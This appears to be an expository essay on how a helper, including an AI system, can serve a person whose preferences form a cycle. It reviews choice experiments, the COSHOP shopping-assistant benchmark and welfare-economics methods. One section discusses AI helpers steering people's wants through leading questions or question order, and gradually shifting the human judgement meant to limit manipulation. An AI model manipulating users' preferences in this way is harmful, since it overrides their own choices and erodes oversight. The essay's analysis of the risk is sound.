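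The results are less secure for some rules than for others. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data so that people with many conflicts no longer counted for more than people with few. Transitivity and property alpha were the only rules for which it found firm evidence that people revising their choices favoured the rule over its opposite. These are the two rules the diner breaks.

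Bayle and colleagues ran a new online experiment on property alpha with 451 people. This time 78% wanted the rule, but 51% wanted its opposite, so many participants were probably agreeing without much thought. Among people whose choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, the average person changed their choices to match it in 21% of cases for property alpha and 7% for its opposite. The effect is real, but it was much weaker than in the original laboratory data, where the figure for property alpha was 71%.

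Bayle and colleagues did not repeat the test for transitivity, because too few people choose the opposite rule and then break it to allow a good comparison. Nielsen and Rehbeck's result for transitivity therefore rests on 41 conflicts. Bayle and colleagues add that one lottery was clearly the best in two of the three sets used to test transitivity. Anyone who chose in a cycle from those sets had probably made a mistake that was easy to see afterwards, whereas none of curry, pizza and salad is clearly the best.

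### Why another experiment found the opposite

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their main experiment, 68% of the 237 participants wanted their choices made for them according to transitivity, and 28% broke the rule. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the transitivity violations that fit either definition, 73% were intentional.

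Part of the disagreement is about whom to count. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at conflicts among people who had selected the rule. Herweg and colleagues object that this leaves out the people most likely to break a rule on purpose. But people who turn down a rule don't always disagree with it. Some like to make their own choices, or expect to follow the rule without help. If they then break it by accident and don't bother to revise anything, Herweg and colleagues wrongly count the violation as intentional.

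When Herweg and colleagues counted only the people who had initially wanted transitivity, the intentional share fell from 73% to 43%. The same calculation on Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures gives about 7%. The difference in whom they counted therefore explains a little under half of the gap between the two studies.

The effects of the other differences are harder to separate. Herweg and colleagues left out the absurd opposite rules, which may have made the sensible ones look better in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study. They called each rule a "choice assistant" instead of a "decision rule". They showed people all their choices under a rule together, including those that already followed it, while Nielsen and Rehbeck showed one conflict at a time. They also used lotteries that could give people a reason to break the rules, such as avoiding the regret of missing a large prize that the other lottery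 would have paid. How they displayed the lotteries seems not to matter much for transitivity, since the intentional share was 83% when they switched to Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer display.

A helper should not assume either that the diner's cycle is a mistake or that the diner means it. Both are common, and how often each occurs seems to depend on what people are choosing between and how someone asks them about it.

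### Whether corrected choices last

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) comes closest to showing what happens when a helper asks again later. In it, 596 students made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and 237 of them came back two to four weeks later. When a student's choices formed a cycle, a message on the computer explained that it could not work out how to rank the options and asked whether the student would like to rank them, with the option to refuse.

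The students who attended both sessions agreed to rank the options in 73% of the cycles they saw. At the start of the first session, cycles occurred in 38% of the places where they could, and by the end of the second this had fallen to 5%. The fall is partly due to the method, because the computer changed each person's choices to match their ranking, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle. The results show that most people will rank the options when asked, but not that they already had a ranking.

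The choices students made afresh at the second session are more informative. The average student started the first session with 1.1 cycles out of a possible three and ended it with 0.1. At the start of the second session the figure was back to 0.8, so most of the improvement had gone. A diner who sorts out their preferences may well choose in a circle again a few weeks later.

There is also some evidence that the revisions moved people towards something stable. The students' choices matched across the two sessions 68% of the time before they revised them and 72% afterwards. If they had revised their answers only to satisfy the experimenters, there would be little reason for the two sets of revised choices to agree more. The increase is small, though, and more than a quarter of the choices still differed.

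Just before the students made their first investment choices in each session, Benjamin and colleagues also asked them about a game-show winner who prefers the first of three piles of prizes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Just over half said they could imagine feeling that way. Their answers had almost no connection with how often their own choices formed cycles.

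### Questions that a person cannot answer yet

When students refused to rank the options in a cycle, their most common reason (46%) was that they didn't know what they preferred. Only 15% of refusals were because the options seemed equally good. Some of these students may have had incomplete preferences, which questioning wouldn't fill in. Others may have lacked something a helper could provide, such as experience or knowledge of the options.

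Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, propose a model of how this works, called COPREF, short for "co-constructed preferences". It divides the features of a product into three kinds, according to what a person needs before they can form a preference:

- For a *search feature*, such as price, a question is enough. The diner can say straight away that they want to spend less than £15.
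- For an *experience feature*, the person needs examples. The diner may not know how hot they like a curry until they have tasted a mild one and a hot one.
- For a *credence feature*, the person needs an explanation. A diner who is watching their cholesterol can't say which cooking fat they prefer until someone explains the difference between ghee and rapeseed oil.

The same feature can be of different kinds for different people, since a cook would need no explanation of ghee.

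Saracay and colleagues tested the idea by asking 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, people could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody could state a preference for all ten features straight away. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples they had asked for, and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. Saracay and colleagues call these preferences "unlocked", but they counted any written preference, so the figures don't show how firmly people held them.

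They then built a benchmark, COSHOP, to test whether AI shopping assistants can help people in this way. Another language model plays a shopper for clothes, films or books. The shopper has a particular item in mind but at first knows only a few of its own preferences, and learns the rest only if the assistant asks, shows or explains in the right way. After up to five turns of conversation, the assistant searches a catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the shopper picks the right one.

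Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but when it had to help the shopper work out those preferences, the shopper chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. Across the five models and three product categories tested, the best result was GPT-5.2's for clothes, where it recommended the right item 65% of the time but the shopper recognised it only 56% of the time.

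The assistants asked plenty of questions. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine per conversation, a fifth of them to confirm something the shopper had already said. No model explained technical features without being asked, and when the assistants showed examples, they tended to describe them using features the shopper already knew about. When Saracay and colleagues replaced one model's descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that a helper whose questions go unanswered should try showing examples or explaining features before it asks again.

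COSHOP leaves out the diner's main difficulty. Each simulated shopper has one hidden target, so there is always a right answer, and the shopper never changes or forgets a preference once it has formed. An assistant could score perfectly on COSHOP and still not know how to help someone who keeps choosing in a circle after tasting all three dishes and reading every ingredient.

### What a question is worth

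Questions take time and can annoy people, so a helper needs a way to decide whether to ask. Suppose the kitchen has only curry and salad left, and the helper thinks there is a 60% chance the diner wants curry. Bringing the right dish is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth nothing. If the helper asks, the diner's answer will be right 90% of the time, whichever dish they want.

- Without asking, the helper brings curry and expects 0.6 × 10 = 6.
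- After asking, the helper brings whatever the diner says and expects 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Asking is therefore worthwhile if the burden of asking is less than 3. The more reliable the helper's guess, the less the question is worth. If the guess is 80% reliable, the question is worth 1. At 90% it is worth nothing, because the guess is already as reliable as the answer.

A second question is worth much less than the first, even if the diner's errors are independent. If the diner has said curry, the chance that they want it is 93%, and a second answer of "salad" would not change the helper's mind, so asking again is worthless. If the diner has said salad, the chance that they want it is about 86%, and asking again is worth about 0.4. A waiter should therefore accept an expected answer and check a surprising one if checking takes little effort.

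This calculation assumes that the diner already wants one of the dishes, and that the guess and the answer are more or less accurate reports of which one. If the diner's preferences really form a cycle, they would choose each dish over one alternative and reject it for another, so there may be no single dish that they want. A waiter who asks "Salad or curry?" hears "salad", brings it and counts that as a success. If the kitchen also had pizza, a waiter who asked "Salad or pizza?" would hear "pizza" and count that as a success too.

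The sum also goes wrong if the question creates the preference. Suppose the diner has no view about curry and salad until the waiter speaks, and then wants whatever they say they want. Their answer is always right. Whether the waiter says "You'll be having the curry, won't you?" or "The salad is very good tonight", the diner orders the suggested dish and is happy with it, and the score is 10. A helper that learned from these scores would have no reason to avoid leading questions, and might come to favour them because they get quick, firm answers.

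### How asking can create the answer

Benjamin and colleagues found direct signs of this. When students in one group had chosen differently between two descriptions of the same investment and then changed a choice, the researchers asked them why. In 46% of cases the students said they had made a mistake the first time. In another 38% they chose the explanation "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." The researchers take this to mean that thinking helped people understand their own preferences. It could equally mean that the questions created new preferences, and that different questions would have created different ones.

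People are open to persuasion about how they should choose. Bayle and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers gave people arguments for and against the rule that whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. In one with 147 participants, those who had broken the rule read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read an argument for breaking it. Everyone then chose again. Of the 60 people who had broken the rule, 32 now followed it, and of the 87 who had followed it, 33 now broke it. The number of people breaking the rule rose only from 60 to 61, but more than two in five participants had switched sides.

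Some of the people who changed their answers would have done so anyway, since people often answer differently when they face the same choice twice. But 31 of the 33 people who started to break the rule did so in the particular way that the argument for breaking it supported. A helper that gave everyone only the argument for consistency would probably have concluded that most violations were mistakes, while one that gave only the opposite argument might have concluded that many people reject the rule.

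A preference can be worth following even if a question prompted it. If the diner had never thought about weekdays and weekends until the helper asked, "salad on weekdays" may still be a good summary of what matters to them. But the diner might have said "curry on weekdays" with equal conviction if the helper had put the question differently. In that case the helper has chosen the diner's meals, possibly without either of them noticing.

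### Whether help and manipulation can be told apart

An AI safety researcher has argued that there may be no sharp boundary between helping someone decide and manipulating them. We usually want a helper to give people what they want without tampering with what they want. But people's wants are often unsettled, and almost anything a helper says can change them. Even a plain fact, such as how much salt is in a curry, can make a diner no longer want it.

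According to this argument, our ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. We say that someone was manipulated when their action seems to come from another person's will instead of their own. This treats a person's own will as uncaused, but every want has causes, including hunger, habit and what other people have said. The better a helper can predict how each remark will affect the diner, the harder it is to tell which of the resulting wants are really the diner's. In practice, whether people call an influence "advice" or "manipulation" tends to depend on whether they like the result.

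The researcher considers several ways to draw the line and finds a problem with each. A helper could avoid changing the person's wants at all, but then it could hardly tell them anything. It could move them only towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection, but nobody knows how to train an AI system to aim for that. Or it could give information without caring what the person ends up wanting. The researcher finds this appealing but thinks such a helper would teach poorly, because explaining something difficult means caring whether the other person understands it, and beliefs are closely connected to wants.

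One commenter suggested a definition of deception that doesn't mention free will. A deceives B if A says something false or misleading that predictably gives B false beliefs, and B then acts on them in a way that serves A. This covers a waiter who lies that the salad has run out so the kitchen can use up the curry. Another commenter pointed out that someone can steer a person with unsettled preferences using only accurate information, which the definition doesn't cover. For example, a waiter can steer the diner to any of the three meals just by choosing the order of the questions.

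Another reply distinguished what people ultimately value from their plans for getting it. Telling someone that a shop is closed changes their plan to go there but not what they care about, so a helper that avoids changing people's values could still tell them. The distinction helps when the values are clear, but it is hard to apply to a diner who cares about taste, price and health and has never decided how to weigh them, because a remark about any one of them could affect the weighting.

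Others accepted that the boundary is blurred but thought that this mattered less in practice. One argued that people can judge where to draw it well enough to get results they would be very happy with, even if not the best possible ones. The original argument already included an answer to this, which is that if a helper learns what counts as manipulation from human judgement, and can gradually shift that judgement, the standard may drift along with the behaviour it is supposed to limit.

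That danger is most serious for an AI system that advises millions of people over many years. A waiter can be expected to have no stake in what a diner orders, while still caring whether the diner understands what is in the curry. But the waiter does have a stake if the restaurant pays a bonus for every curry sold, and a company that builds an AI helper may have similar incentives. Whoever builds the helper should therefore make sure that it gains nothing from getting one answer rather than another.

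### Safeguards

The wording and order of questions can influence people even when the helper has no stake in the answers and nobody intends it. Several precautions make these effects smaller or easier to detect.

A helper can vary the wording of its question to check whether the wording affects the answer. It could ask a diner "Would you like to change any of these choices?" one time and "Are you happy with these choices as they are?" another time, and list the dishes in a different order. If the diner's answer changes with the wording, the helper has not found a settled preference. A helper that serves many people can assign the wordings at random. If diners who hear one version tend to choose curry and those who hear the other tend to choose salad, the wording is responsible for the difference, even if every diner is sure of their answer.

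Asking again later shows whether an answer lasts. Waiting a few weeks is better than waiting a few minutes, since people may remember a recent answer and repeat it. But a lasting answer doesn't prove that the preference existed before the first question. The helper may have created the preference when first asking, and the person may have kept it since.

If the helper tells the diner that choosing in a circle could leave them open to a bad series of trades, it should also say that the diner may have good reasons for each choice, such as price on one occasion and health on another. It should make keeping the choices as easy as changing them, and accept "I don't know" as an answer. Benjamin and colleagues offered all of these options, including changing both choices.

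People in the study were also asked to reconsider choices that were already consistent. They changed these only 2% of the time, compared with 46% for inconsistent choices, so being asked was not enough on its own to change their minds. A helper can copy this check by sometimes asking the diner about choices that don't conflict. If the diner revises those just as readily, they are probably responding to the question rather than the conflict.

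Each of these checks takes time, and a waiter can't run them all. For a single dinner, a neutral question with the whole menu in view is enough, because a poor answer spoils only one meal. An adviser who is about to commit someone's savings for thirty years should run every check. If the person's answers still change with the wording, the adviser should tell them so and not treat the latest answer as the true one.

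## Offering what the person would choose from all the options

The diner's pairwise choices form a cycle, but the diner still orders a single dish when all three are on the menu. A helper can predict what the person would pick if every option were available at once, and provide that. For the diner, that means curry. This doesn't require the helper to decide whether the cycle is a mistake, or the diner to revise any preferences.

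The strategy needs a reason to favor the choice from the full set over a pairwise choice that conflicts with it, such as salad over curry. If the kitchen can make all three dishes tonight, it seems natural to go by what the diner chooses when all three are available. Economists have a more general justification, which also shows when the strategy gives no answer.

### The unambiguous choice relation

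In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) looked for a way to judge what is better for a person whose choices conflict, without guessing at the person's hidden aims. Their unambiguous choice relation ranks X above Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available. To apply it to the diner, the helper looks at every menu that contains both dishes.

| Pair | Picks from the menus that contain both | Result |
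|---|---|---|
| curry, pizza | curry from the pair, curry from all three | curry ranks above pizza |
| pizza, salad | pizza from the pair, curry from all three | pizza ranks above salad |
| curry, salad | salad from the pair, curry from all three | neither ranks above the other |

An option is *unbeaten* on a menu if the relation ranks nothing on that menu above it. Curry is the only unbeaten dish on the full menu, because the relation ranks curry above pizza and pizza above salad. The relation isn't transitive, because it doesn't also rank curry above salad. The helper doesn't need transitivity as long as the relation contains no loop.

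Nothing can rank above a full-set choice, because the person chose it when everything else was available. A similar argument rules out loops. Suppose the relation ranked curry above pizza, pizza above salad and salad above curry. Whichever dish the diner picked from all three, another available dish would rank above it, which the definition forbids. The proof works for a loop of any length, but the person must have chosen from the menu containing every option in the loop. Bernheim and Rangel use the diner's exact pattern as an example, with letters in place of dishes. They point out that if one ignores the full-set choice, the relation forms a loop and every option has another above it.

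They also prove that no other relation can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice. Suppose a rule also ranked curry above salad. The diner has picked salad when curry was available, so the rule would imply that the diner should have picked something else.

This justification is weaker than it looks, because it would support any dish the diner picked from the full menu. If the diner had picked salad, the relation would have ranked salad above curry and curry above pizza, and left pizza and salad unranked. Whichever dish the diner picks, the relation drops the one pairwise choice that conflicts with that pick. The proof therefore shows that a helper who brings the full-menu choice never goes against a preference on which all the person's choices agree, but it does not show that curry is good for the diner.

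Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking the diner which of their choices should count doesn't by itself settle the conflict, because the answer is just one more choice and may conflict with the others. It settles the conflict only if the helper gives it special authority, and nothing in the record of choices justifies doing so. A helper may still have good grounds for trusting what people say after reflection, but that is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong describes.

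### How often the relation gives an answer

A relation that left most pairs of options unranked would be little use to a helper. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2020) measured how much guidance the relation gives for two very different sets of real choices.

In the first, 102 Italian students chose between plans that each paid €48 in instalments over nine months. The plans came in two groups of four, and each student chose from every possible menu within each group, making 22 choices in all. Of the students, 53% made conflicting choices. They either took one plan over another from one menu and did the reverse from a different menu, or their choices formed a longer loop. For these students, the relation ranked 80% of the pairs and left an average of 1.32 plans unbeaten on each menu.

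For the students whose choices conflicted, the relation left 54% of the plans on an average menu unbeaten, compared with 78% for simulated students who chose at random. Because the menus were short, the lowest possible figure, with one unbeaten plan per menu, was 42%. The relation therefore captured a good deal of order in choices that no single ranking could fit, though for 9% of the students with conflicting choices it ranked half of the pairs or fewer.

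The second set of choices came from ten years of grocery shopping by 1,193 Americans who lived alone. Bouacida and Martin grouped each month's purchases into six categories, such as frozen food and dairy products, and treated the result as one choice from everything the person could have afforded. Every shopper's choices contained a cycle. The relation ranked 99.2% of the pairs and left about 1.3 options unbeaten per menu. Most of that 99.2% has nothing to do with the shoppers' tastes, because the relation also ranked 97.9% of the pairs when Bouacida and Martin simulated people who bought food at random. For 19% of the shoppers, the relation itself contained a cycle, which can happen because the data do not include a choice from every possible menu.

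The most relevant test for a helper is whether the relation predicts choices that weren't used to work it out. Bouacida and Martin removed a menu, worked out the relation from the remaining choices, and checked whether the person's actual pick was among the removed menu's unbeaten options. It was for 91% of the students' picks and 69% of the shoppers'. These figures overstate how often a helper that has to bring a single dish would be right, because an average of 1.3 options were unbeaten for the students and 1.9 for the shoppers, and matching any of them counted as a success.

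Bouacida and Martin add that the relation may give less guidance when someone manipulates how the options appear, because the person's choices then contradict each other more directly. Restaurants and online shops routinely manipulate how options appear.

### Decoys and long lists

Suppose the restaurant adds a second curry that is smaller and more expensive than the first. The original curry now looks like a bargain, and a diner who would have picked salad over it picks the curry instead. Marketing researchers call the added dish a *decoy*. A helper that brings what the diner would choose from the whole menu will now bring the original curry, so the restaurant has changed what the helper does by adding a dish that nobody wants.

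The unambiguous choice relation is harder to manipulate with a decoy, because a decoy can remove a ranking but can't reverse it. The diner has now picked salad when curry was available and curry when salad was available, so the relation leaves the two unranked. A helper that checks the relation as well as the full-set choice will notice that whether the diner picks curry over salad depends on what else is on the menu.

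Pizza has a similar effect in the diner's own record. The diner never orders pizza when curry is available, but adding pizza to the menu changes the pick from salad to curry. Pizza may be working as a decoy, or its presence may change something the diner cares about. A helper can find out how far a pick depends on the rest of the menu by removing the other options one at a time. The diner still picks curry when salad is removed but not when pizza is removed, so the helper can ask about pizza. The helper shouldn't assume that decoys are at work everywhere, because McCausland and colleagues found evidence against such effects on menus of ordinary goods, though nobody had designed those menus to sell a particular item.

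Long menus cause a different problem, because people may not consider everything on them. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, cites studies showing that people tend to pick whatever comes first on a list, such as the first candidate on a ballot. They may also give up and choose nothing. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper, loosely based on a well-known experiment with jams, who takes strawberry jam whenever only one other flavour is available but takes nothing from the full set of thirty. Strawberry is also unbeaten under the unambiguous choice relation, because every alternative appears on some menu from which the shopper takes strawberry. Bernheim and Rangel think both answers are defensible. A helper that brought no jam, because that is what the shopper would choose from everything in the shop, would be following the strategy correctly but probably wouldn't be helping.

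Bernheim suggests relying on choices between two options if order effects appear only on longer lists. This works for most people, but not for the diner, whose three pairwise choices form a cycle that only the choice from the full menu breaks. For someone like the diner, it is better to keep the full menu and reduce the influence of its layout. The helper can vary the order of the dishes, as it would to test for framing, or arrange them so that none comes first. With thirty dishes, it will probably have to draw up a shortlist, which gives it a large say in the result.

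### Who decides what the full set is

The kitchen could also make soup, and the diner could eat at the restaurant next door, so "every option" has no natural limit. The diner's record shows that the choice can depend on where someone sets the limit. If the restaurant stops serving salad, the diner picks curry over pizza. If it stops serving curry, the diner picks pizza over salad, and if it stops serving pizza, the diner picks salad over curry. So whoever decides which dish to leave out can get the diner to order any of the three, and can truthfully say each time that the diner chose from everything available.

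Adding dishes can matter as much as removing them. If soup is added to the menu, the diner might pick soup, keep picking curry, or switch to pizza, and the helper can't tell which from the four recorded choices. The safest approach is for someone who gains nothing from the result to settle the full set of options before anyone predicts the choice, and to include everything the helper could supply within the person's budget. If it is unclear whether an option belongs, the helper can predict the choice with and without it, and needs to resolve the question only if the two predictions differ.

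Nobody can observe choices from every possible menu once there are more than a few options. With n options, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 menus of at least two, which is 4 menus for three dishes, 1,013 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. More observation also doesn't always make the relation more informative. Once the diner has chosen from every menu of the three dishes, watching them choose again can only remove rankings, because each new choice either agrees with the existing rankings or contradicts at least one.

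Bringing someone a dish is also different from letting them pick it. Bernheim gives the example of a man on a diet whose enjoyment of lunch depends on the whole menu, because turning down tempting dishes irritates him. The dish he picks from a menu that includes pizza may not be the one he would most like someone to bring him without showing him a menu. Bernheim usually advises assuming that choosing affects a person only through what they end up with, since otherwise their choices offer no guidance to anyone choosing for them. When that assumption seems wrong, the helper can ask, "If I brought you lunch without showing you a menu, what should it be?"

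### Wrong predictions and mistaken choices

If the helper has never seen the diner choose from the full menu, the cycle doesn't help it predict that choice. Each dish wins once and loses once, so the record would look the same if we renamed curry as pizza, pizza as salad and salad as curry. Any method that uses only the three pairwise choices and treats the dishes alike must therefore treat all three as equally likely picks, and the helper would be right one time in three.

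A helper can better predict what a diner would choose from the whole menu if it knows what the diner has ordered from longer menus elsewhere, what similar people order, or what the diner says they would pick. Bernheim warns that hypothetical choices differ systematically from real ones, and recommends combining several kinds of evidence. But if the diner is present and the menu is short, showing them the whole menu takes less effort and is more reliable. Prediction is most useful when the person is away or has too many decisions to make.

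Even a correct prediction of what the person would choose may reproduce a mistake. Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options, given the information available to them, and chooses differently when they understand. This avoids defining a mistake as a choice that goes against what the person really prefers, which is circular if the helper has to infer their preferences from their choices.

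Suppose the diner orders curry from the full menu, takes a bite and says, "I wish I'd had the pizza." This may only mean that the diner feels differently now. But if they say, "I didn't see it was marked hot. I'd have ordered the pizza," they have identified what they misunderstood and what they would have chosen otherwise. Bernheim would then leave the choice of curry out of the evidence.

If the diner misread the menu when picking salad over curry, removing that choice gives the relation a complete ranking of curry, pizza and salad, which solves the problem. If they misread the full menu when choosing from it, removing that choice brings the cycle back, so the helper has to show them the menu again with the curry's heat clearly marked.

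Bernheim describes an experiment he ran with Ambuehl and Lusardi that detected mistakes by offering people the same return described in two ways. One investment put $10 into an account that earned 6% compound interest a day for 15 days. The other promised $24 after 15 days, which is the same amount to the nearest dollar. A person who offers different prices for the two must be reacting to the description, whatever their attitude to risk or waiting. If they also fail a test on compound interest, there is good reason to discard their price for the first investment and trust their price for the second.

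The experiment also tested whether teaching people about compound interest helped. The lessons improved their knowledge and moved their prices in the right direction, but their decisions were no better overall. People responded to the motivational parts of the lessons rather than the substance, so they raised their prices indiscriminately. A helper that explains the menu could have the same effect. If a diner orders more salad after a talk about nutrition, the helper should check whether they learned something about the dishes or only that they're expected to choose salad.

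### Repairing the choices into the nearest ranking

A rival strategy is to look for the coherent ranking closest to the person's choices and act on that. There are several ways to measure closeness. The Houtman–Maks score counts how many choices a ranking gets wrong, while the *swaps index*, which Apesteguia and Ballester proposed in 2015, also takes account of how badly it gets them wrong. For each choice, it counts the available options that the ranking places above the one the person picked, and then weights the count by how often the person faces that menu. If the diner faces all four menus equally often, the six possible rankings have these costs:

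| Ranking | Curry picked over pizza | Pizza picked over salad | Salad picked over curry | Curry picked from all three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| curry, pizza, salad | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| curry, salad, pizza | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| salad, curry, pizza | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| pizza, curry, salad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| pizza, salad, curry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| salad, pizza, curry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

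The best ranking is curry, pizza, salad, which contradicts only one of the diner's choices. On the full menu, the helper brings curry, as it would if it followed the full-set choice. The two strategies differ when the kitchen runs out of pizza. The repaired ranking puts curry above salad, so the helper brings curry, even though the diner always picks salad when only those two dishes are available. The unambiguous choice relation leaves curry and salad unranked, so a helper using it would have no grounds to overrule the diner.

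The result also depends on how often each menu comes up. Suppose the kitchen often runs out of pizza, so that the diner faces salad and curry three times as often as any other menu. The ranking that puts curry first and salad last now scores 3, while salad, curry, pizza still scores 2 and becomes the best because it has the lowest score. The helper would conclude that the diner likes salad most, even though the diner still makes the same choice from every menu. Bouacida and Martin call this approach less conservative than the unambiguous choice relation, because it uses frequencies to settle comparisons that the choices alone don't settle.

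In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, a proposal on an AI safety forum, niplav uses a simpler measure. The method is to draw an arrow from each preferred option to the one it beats, then look for the complete ranking that requires the fewest added or deleted arrows. The diner's cycle has three arrows. Reaching the ranking curry, pizza, salad takes two edits: deleting the arrow from salad to curry and adding one from curry to salad. Two edits are also enough to reach pizza, salad, curry, or to reach salad, curry, pizza. The method therefore produces three equally good answers, each with a different dish at the top.

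The person's choice from the full set could break the tie, but arrows between pairs of dishes can't represent that choice. niplav's list of inconsistencies that the method can't encode includes preferences that change with the option set. Ties are common. When niplav tried every possible pattern of arrows between four options, only about 6% had a single best repair, and the average number of equally good repairs rose with the number of options. The method is also slow because it checks every possible ranking, and ten dishes have 3,628,800 rankings.

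### Taking account of how strong each preference is

The methods so far treat every pairwise choice as equally strong. If the helper knows how strongly the diner feels about each choice, it can use *Hodge decomposition*, which divides a set of pairwise strengths into a part that comes from a ranking and a part made up only of cycles. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced this use of the technique to combine the judgements of many voters, but the arithmetic is the same for one person.

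Suppose the diner would pay £3 to have curry instead of pizza, £2 to have pizza instead of salad, and £1 to have salad instead of curry. Each dish's score is the total of its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of dishes:

- Curry wins by 3 and loses by 1, so its score is (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3.
- Pizza wins by 2 and loses by 3, so its score is (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3.
- Salad wins by 1 and loses by 2, so its score is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3.

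When every pair has a strength, as here, the differences between these scores fit the strengths with the smallest possible sum of squared errors. The next step is to see how much of the strengths the scores leave unexplained.

| Choice | Strength | Difference in scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| curry over pizza | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| pizza over salad | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| salad over curry | 1 | −1 | 2 |

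The remainder is a pure cycle, with the same strength at every step. The squared strengths add up to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The scores account for 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 of this and the cycle for 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, or 86% of the total. If the diner had instead been willing to pay £5 to have curry rather than salad, the scores would have matched all three strengths exactly, leaving no cycle.

*Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) describes the size of the inconsistent part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. This measure is the most useful thing the method offers a helper. The paper also distinguishes inconsistencies among closely ranked options from those among options ranked far apart. The scores put curry first, but 86% of the squared strength is in the cycle, so a helper should place very little trust in them. They also put pizza level with salad, although the diner would pay £2 to have pizza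 instead. The swaps index gives no comparable warning, because a value of 1 sounds small.

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) uses the same division into linear and cyclic parts to build statistical models of intransitive choices. A helper could use such a model to predict what the diner will pick from each pair, without treating the cyclic part as noise. But the helper would still have to decide which dish to bring, and the decomposition doesn't use the diner's choice from the full set. If all three pairwise preferences were equally strong, every dish would score zero, and the helper would treat a diner with firm views about each pair as if they had no preference.

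Repair does the least harm to people whose preferences are already nearly coherent. Bernheim and Rangel prove that as a person's choices get closer to those of someone maximising a utility function, the unambiguous choice relation approaches the ranking given by that function. The two strategies therefore recommend almost the same things for nearly coherent people. They differ more for people like the diner, whose repaired ranking depends heavily on which measure of closeness the helper uses.

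### Building a utility function from a person's reasons

In a 2019 research agenda, Stuart Armstrong proposed a more ambitious form of repair, synthesising a person's preferences into a utility function. Because choices alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make, as described earlier, Armstrong starts from the comparisons people make in their own minds, such as "this would taste better" or "that would be healthier". These are *partial preferences*, because each covers only some features of a few situations. A helper would identify them, partly by asking short hypothetical questions, then weight and combine them. The result would also depend on the person's views about their own preferences, such as wishing they cared less about price.

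This has a clear advantage for a diner whose cycle comes from a conflict between taste, price and health, because it deals with the reasons behind the choices. But small differences in how much each aim counts can decide the result. Curry is best on taste, pizza on price and salad on health, and each dish comes second on one of the other two aims and last on the other. If each aim gives two points to its best dish, one to the next and none to the worst, all three dishes score 3 with equal weights. If taste counts for 10% more than the other two aims, curry scores 3.2, pizza 3.1 and salad 3.0. If health counts for 10% more instead, salad comes first, and if price does, pizza comes first.

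A small difference in the weights therefore decides what the diner eats, and the diner may never have settled on any weights. Armstrong aims for an adequate utility function and does not claim that there is one correct synthesis. Different reasonable choices in the synthesis would produce different functions. That may be acceptable if they all avoid terrible outcomes, which matters most for a powerful AI system. Avoiding terrible outcomes helps a waiter less, because none of the three dishes is terrible and the waiter still has to choose one.

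### Whether repair assumes a rational agent inside the person

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object in principle to repairing incoherent preferences. They observe that many economists treat departures from the standard theory of rational choice as mistakes, and then try to work out what the person would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. In their view, this approach pictures a person as a rational agent with coherent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes poor attention, faulty memory and weak self-control. But nobody explains how this inner agent thinks, or why its preferences would be coherent.

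*Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* (Collins, 2018) describes an example Sugden later used to develop the point. Joe takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria display. He has no false beliefs about either and just feels like eating whatever is in front. SuperReasoner, an imaginary person with Joe's feelings but perfect intelligence, memory and self-control, still feels like eating whatever is in front. Removing every fault in Joe's reasoning has not produced a preference that stays the same wherever the cake is, so there may be no such preference to recover.

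The diner could be in the same position. Someone who picks whichever dish wins on more aims, and uses taste to break a three-way tie, will choose in a circle however well they reason. More intelligence or self-control would only help them apply the rule faster or stick to it. The cycle goes away only if they adopt a different rule, and the standard theory of choice doesn't determine which one.

One defence of repair is that it doesn't need an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On this account, repaired preferences only have to be coherent and needn't come from a hidden process of reasoning. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't tell a helper which coherent preferences to choose. All six rankings of the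 dishes are coherent, and three tie for closest to the diner's pairwise choices.

Bernheim's "unified approach" avoids the inner agent by giving up the search for coherent preferences. Bernheim regards "true preferences" as fictions, useful at most for describing behaviour. A person choosing must weigh many separate feelings and concerns afresh each time, so the weights can vary with the situation even if the person makes no mistake. Bernheim therefore sets aside choices that rest on a misunderstanding of the options, then applies the unambiguous choice relation to the rest and accepts that some pairs will be left unranked.

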